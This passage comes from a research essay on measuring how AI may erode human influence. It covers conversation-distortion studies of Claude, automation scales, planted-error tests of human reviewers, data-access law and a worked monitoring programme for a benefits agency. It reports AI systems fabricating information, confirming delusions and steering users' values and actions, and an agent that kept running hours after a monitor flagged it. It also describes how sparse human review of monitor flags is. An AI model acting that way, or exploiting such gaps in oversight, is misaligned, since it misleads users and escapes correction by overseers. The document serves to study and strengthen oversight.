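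In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) keep their indicators separate for another reason. The available surveys of AI adoption cover different populations and use different definitions, so merging them would give false precision. They also point out that no consistent worldwide data exist on which tasks firms delegate to AI or how often people override it. Kulveit and colleagues' economic indicators would need those data.

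*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting might detect disempowerment before its worst effects. But *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People who notice that they are losing influence may organise against it, so a measured trend could slow, reverse or split between countries. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition penalises those who resist. Researchers could collect evidence on this disagreement by also recording where institutions give decisions back to people, and whether those institutions then fall behind others.

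### Automation scales and human participation

Some measures of AI at work go beyond counting users. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports, sorts conversations with Claude by the type of work involved and by whether the user hands over a task or works through it with the AI. The Human Agency Scale, developed at Stanford University, has five levels, from tasks that AI can do alone to tasks that depend on a person throughout.

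AI companies' own research shows how quickly such scales can reach their limits. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic estimates that in more than 90% of its research and development work, AI does at least large parts of the task under close human direction, which leaves that figure little room to rise. The share of work that AI leads, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Tracking only the lower threshold would have missed most of this change.

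Ratios of AI work to human work have no upper limit, but they are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 days of AI agents' work for each day of human work. If the ratio doubled, people might have lost control of the research, or they might be running more experiments of their own choosing. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report who makes the important decisions. Each company would list the decisions it reserves for people, such as approving a large training run or deploying a new model, and disclose any that an AI agent made anyway.

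Moon and Boudreaux recommend something similar for society as a whole. Policymakers would set a minimum human presence in the decisive coalitions of high-stakes institutions, such as governments, armed forces and critical infrastructure. Developers, who already test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, would add "agency evaluations" to test whether a system reduces the number of people in those coalitions or changes which options reach them. Institutions would track the coalitions' membership over many years, because each change may not look alarming on its own.

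An institution whose members always follow an AI's advice can still meet a participation threshold on paper. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns of this outcome, in which people keep formal authority but lose effective influence. It treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. Moon and Boudreaux's last proposal, a benchmark for reversibility, would test for those means by having an organisation assess whether it still has the expertise, institutional knowledge and procedures to return decisions to people.

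### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

The largest direct measurement so far concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, January 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill counts only if it leads to one of these, so someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after buying a satnav is no less empowered.

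The researchers looked for three corresponding kinds of distortion. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could distort the person's view of reality by describing the forest as degraded scrubland. It could distort their value judgement by pressing them to put economic needs above a forest they care about. It could distort their action by drafting a public comment that does not express their position.

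A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe type was reality distortion, such as the AI confirming a delusion or fabricating information, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe distortion of value judgements and of actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations with severe reality distortion every day.

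Moderate or severe ratings were much more common in personal conversations. They occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about society and culture or health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Monitoring only AI use at work would therefore miss the areas where this kind of disempowerment is most likely.

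These figures measure the potential for distortion. A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are or what they did after closing the chat. If someone asks Claude to write a message ending a relationship and sends it unchanged, the message might say exactly what they meant. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users who regretted sending an AI-drafted message or acted on a false belief. They found signs of harm from reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, from distorted actions in 0.018%, and from distorted value judgements in none. They consider these rates lower bounds, because people may never notice a distortion or may not return to tell the chatbot about it.

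The classifier adds uncertainty in the other direction. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rating, but on the four-level scale used, an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. Severe cases are so rare that if the classifier wrongly rated just one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for two-thirds of the 0.076%. The researchers warn against treating their results as precise estimates.

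The study also reports that the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion appears to have risen from late 2024 to late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period, so this analysis used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the rise, because the rate also increased within the topics with the highest risk.

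But people who rate conversations are not a random sample, and their reasons for rating may have changed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations, or 5%, contain distortion, and 300 of the others are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model eliminates those complaints, the share rises to 50 out of 700, or about 7%, even though the number of conversations with distortion is the same. Users may also have grown more willing to discuss personal problems. The increase followed the release of new Claude models but took several months, so the researchers do not attribute it to any single cause.

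Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher proportion of thumbs up than conversations in general. The proportion was lower than usual where users had visibly regretted an action, but higher than usual where they had adopted a false belief. A company that relied on customer satisfaction to detect disempowerment could therefore mistake some of the worst cases for successes.

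### Telling help from lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Adoption figures alone cannot distinguish the two, so the forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests combining these figures with interviews of the people who use AI in each setting. It also offers three signs that indicate disempowerment more directly: people can no longer predict what a system will do, they report feeling disempowered, or they approve AI decisions without checking them.

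Measuring how well people can predict results captures an aspect of empowerment that measuring adoption misses. The post gives the example of artists, who are empowered if they can realise a particular vision. Someone who types prompts into an image generator until a good picture appears is closer to curating. A researcher could measure the difference by asking people to describe the result before they see it. But people can also predict results they can't influence, as when a claimant knows that an automated system will refuse their application.

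Self-reports are cheap to collect, and they are the only direct evidence of how people experience their own influence. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and observation. The participants most often said that AI made them more capable. One business owner said it had raised her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%. She kept using it even after it promised to prepare an investor presentation and failed ten hours before the meeting.

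If asked whether AI had empowered them, these people would have given mostly positive answers. Yet some also feared that they were losing mental skills, and few felt any influence over what AI would do to society. Beacock and colleagues warn that an immediate feeling of greater agency may not bring material benefits or lasting capability. The Claude study is consistent with this warning, since most of the users who acted on false beliefs showed no regret. Researchers should therefore ask separately about tasks, skills and influence over institutions, and compare the answers with what people can actually do.

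### Planted errors

The post's third suggestion is to send reviewers cases they should reject and see whether they do. Other industries already use such tests. Pistillo and colleagues note that the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport X-ray screens to see whether staff spot them. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows, alongside samples from real patients.

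There is good reason to test people who supervise AI in the same way. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed that an AI system, rather than another person, had made the mistake. Walter (2023) argues that institutions should rely on human monitors only where someone has shown that they prevent harm in that use, and planted errors are a practical way to show this.

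Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting errors for reviewers to catch, alongside less direct checks. Warning signs include spending no more time on complicated cases than on simple ones, or ceasing to ask for more information when the stakes rise. A reviewer who misses planted errors might need a break, a different task or retraining. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use against staff, and that people may start working to satisfy the measure.

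The test also needs correct cases, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The test probably overstates how well people perform in ordinary work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, reviewers behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

Testing reviewers alone can also miss the main weakness in a system. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of those. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people therefore see at most one in a million of all the records. Even perfect reviewers could catch very little at that rate. Testers should therefore insert the errors at the start of the process and measure how many get past both the automated monitors and the people. No AI company has published such a test of its human reviewers.

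A commenter on the forum post also objects that planted errors mainly test for failures that somebody expected, and miss institutions that fail to act even when a reviewer notices a problem. Managers may fear legal liability if they admit to a mistake, or may respond too slowly. Pistillo and colleagues' second measure, the time from an AI's action to a person's correction of it, covers part of this gap. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. Delays could grow much longer in a crisis, since a team that reviewed 50 cases a week would need almost two years to clear 5,000 flags.

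### Who holds the data

Nearly all of these measures depend on private records. *Who's in Charge?* could study 1.5 million conversations because its lead author worked at Anthropic. The paper published its classification prompts so that other companies could repeat the analysis, but outsiders can't do so without those companies' records. Even official reviewers may see only part of the evidence. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the most extensive independent assessment of an AI company so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway.

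Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data from very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission designates these services based on their having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. If the regulator approves, it requires the platform to provide access. A platform can ask for changes to the request if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

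The research must concern either systemic risks in the EU or the platform's measures against them. These risks include harm to elections, public debate and fundamental rights. This scope could cover much of what this kind of monitoring needs from social media, such as data on how ranking changes what people see. Researchers can ask for the results of experiments that a platform has already run, including holdouts, but Article 40 does not entitle them to make it run new ones.

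The article also leaves large gaps. It covers a chatbot only if the service falls within the designated categories, and it does not cover an employer's records of how staff use AI or a government's records of its own decisions. Freedom of information laws and auditors may provide another route to public agencies' records. A researcher who gains a right to data in 2028 cannot study conversations that a company deleted in 2026, so someone has to decide early which records to keep.

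### Comparing the measures

The table compares what each measure needs and how well it would work. The ratings are judgements for a typical large institution, and "full adoption" means everyone there uses AI.

| Measure | Data needed | Who holds the data | Cost and delay | Ease of gaming | At full adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of work or content | Usage records or AI detectors | AI companies, employers, platforms | Low; weeks | Easy: label AI work as human | Stops rising |
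| Share of variance | Outcomes in cases with different AI use | Employers, agencies | Low; months | Moderate: choose which cases to compare | Falls to zero |
| Shapley value | Results for every combination of players | Usually nobody | High; months | Easy: split or merge the players | Needs tests without AI |
| Decisive coalitions | Decision rules and evidence of who follows AI | Institutions | Low for formal rules, high for informal influence; months | Easy: keep people as signatories | Still works if it includes informal influence |
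| Human share from information theory | AI advice paired with final decisions | Institutions | Low; weeks | Easy: overrule at random | Still works |
| Holdout | Outcomes of random cases without AI | Institutions, platforms | Moderate to high; months | Hard if an outsider draws the sample | Works only if the holdout survives |
| Classified conversations | Private chats | AI companies | Moderate; weeks | Moderate: change the categories | Still works |
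| Self-reports | Surveys and interviews | Anyone who collects them | Low; weeks | Easy: change the wording | People may forget how they worked before |
| Planted errors | Test cases with known answers | Institutions | Moderate; weeks | Moderate: warn the staff | Still works |
| Drill without AI | Performance with AI switched off | Institutions | High; a year between results | Moderate: prepare in advance | Still works |

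The cheapest measures are mostly the easiest to game. Holdouts, planted errors and drills are harder to game because they compare performance with an independent standard, but all three need the cooperation of the institution they test. An outside body could run them more credibly if it could choose the cases and dates without telling the institution in advance.

Drills and planted errors are also more informative if they start early. Without a drill from before the institution came to depend on AI, nobody can tell whether poor performance is new. Institutions can start planting errors at any time, but they still need an early result for comparison.

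### A programme for a benefits agency

A benefits agency is a good place to begin because it makes many similar decisions, keeps records of them and can often find out later whether they were right. Suppose an agency receives 200,000 claims a year and an AI system recommends a decision on each one. The agency pays 140,000 automatically and sends the other 60,000 to 50 caseworkers, who see the recommendation before they decide. Four measures together could show how much influence those caseworkers have and whether they could manage without the AI.

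Override logs are the cheapest option. For each claim, the agency would record the recommendation, the final decision, the time a caseworker spent and whether any person saw the claim. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, notes that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. Here the log would show that people see only 30% of claims.

The log cannot explain a change in the override rate. If caseworkers overrule the AI only when it is wrong, then

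override rate = AI's error rate × share of errors caught.

A fall from 8% to 4% could be good or bad news.

| | AI's error rate | Errors caught | Override rate | Claims left wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| The AI has improved | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% |
| Caseworkers check less | 10% | 40% | 4% | 6% |

The agency could tell the last two rows apart by planting errors. Each year it could submit 400 invented claims on which the AI's recommendation is wrong, and block any payments on them. If the sorting process sent 30% of these to caseworkers, they would see 120. A catch rate of 80% would then have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 40%. But 120 claims are far too few to judge individual caseworkers, because each would see only two or three, and someone who catches 80% of errors has a 36% chance of missing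 at least one out of two. The agency should therefore report results only for the whole office, which would also reduce the surveillance problem that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

The invented claims should continue through the process after a caseworker objects. For example, of every 100 errors, 30 might reach a caseworker, who catches 24. Supervisors might uphold 18 objections, and the agency might correct only 9 errors before the payment date. Caseworkers would have caught 80% of the errors they saw, but the agency would have fixed only 9% of all errors, which is the kind of institutional failure the forum commenter had in mind.

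A small holdout would measure the AI's counterfactual impact. The agency would randomly select 1% of all claims (2,000), including some it would otherwise pay automatically, and have caseworkers decide them without seeing the AI's recommendation. Independent reviewers would check 1,000 of these decisions and 1,000 ordinary ones. If 12% of the holdout decisions and 8% of the ordinary ones were wrong, the estimated effect of the AI would be a 4 percentage point reduction in the error rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 6.6. Claimants in the holdout might get slower or worse decisions, so the agency would need to correct any errors the reviewers found.

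The agency would have to decide who works on the holdout. Rotating all 50 caseworkers through it would help them keep their skills, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI for this purpose. A permanent team that never used AI would come closer to the baseline of an agency that never adopted it, but everyone else's skills might fade. Rotation seems the better choice for an agency worried about dependence.

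Once a year, ten caseworkers would spend a week deciding a random sample of all claims with every AI tool switched off, including document search and letter drafting. This drill would test how much work the office could do without AI. The holdout would not test this, because the rest of the office would still be using AI. If the team decided 200 claims in the first drill and 160 a year later, the agency's 50 caseworkers could have handled a quarter of its roughly 4,000 weekly claims without AI in the first year, but only a fifth in the second. The agency could use these results to decide how many people it needs to train, or which urgent claims it must always be able to pay without AI. Checking the accuracy of the drill decisions would show whether staff had kept up their speed by being careless.

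At 20 claims per caseworker per week, the holdout would take about 100 weeks of work, the independent checks another 100 and the drill 10. With a 50-week year, that is about four full-time caseworkers, or 8% of the staff, not including the cost of software and of writing the invented claims. Halving the number of checks would save one of the four caseworkers, but would raise the smallest difference in error rates that the agency could reliably detect from about 4 percentage points to about 5.

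Results have little value if nobody has to act on them. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. The agency could commit to suspending automatic payments if it corrected fewer than a set share of planted errors. An outside auditor should choose the test cases, especially if the agency built the AI system.

All four measures take the eligibility rules as given. If officials used AI to draft those rules, the agency could pass every test while AI shaped who qualified for help. To help detect this, officials could write down their own proposals before seeing the AI's draft, and the agency could publish both. But the agency might change its rules only a few times a year, too few for statistics, so people would have to read the drafts and judge what the AI had changed.
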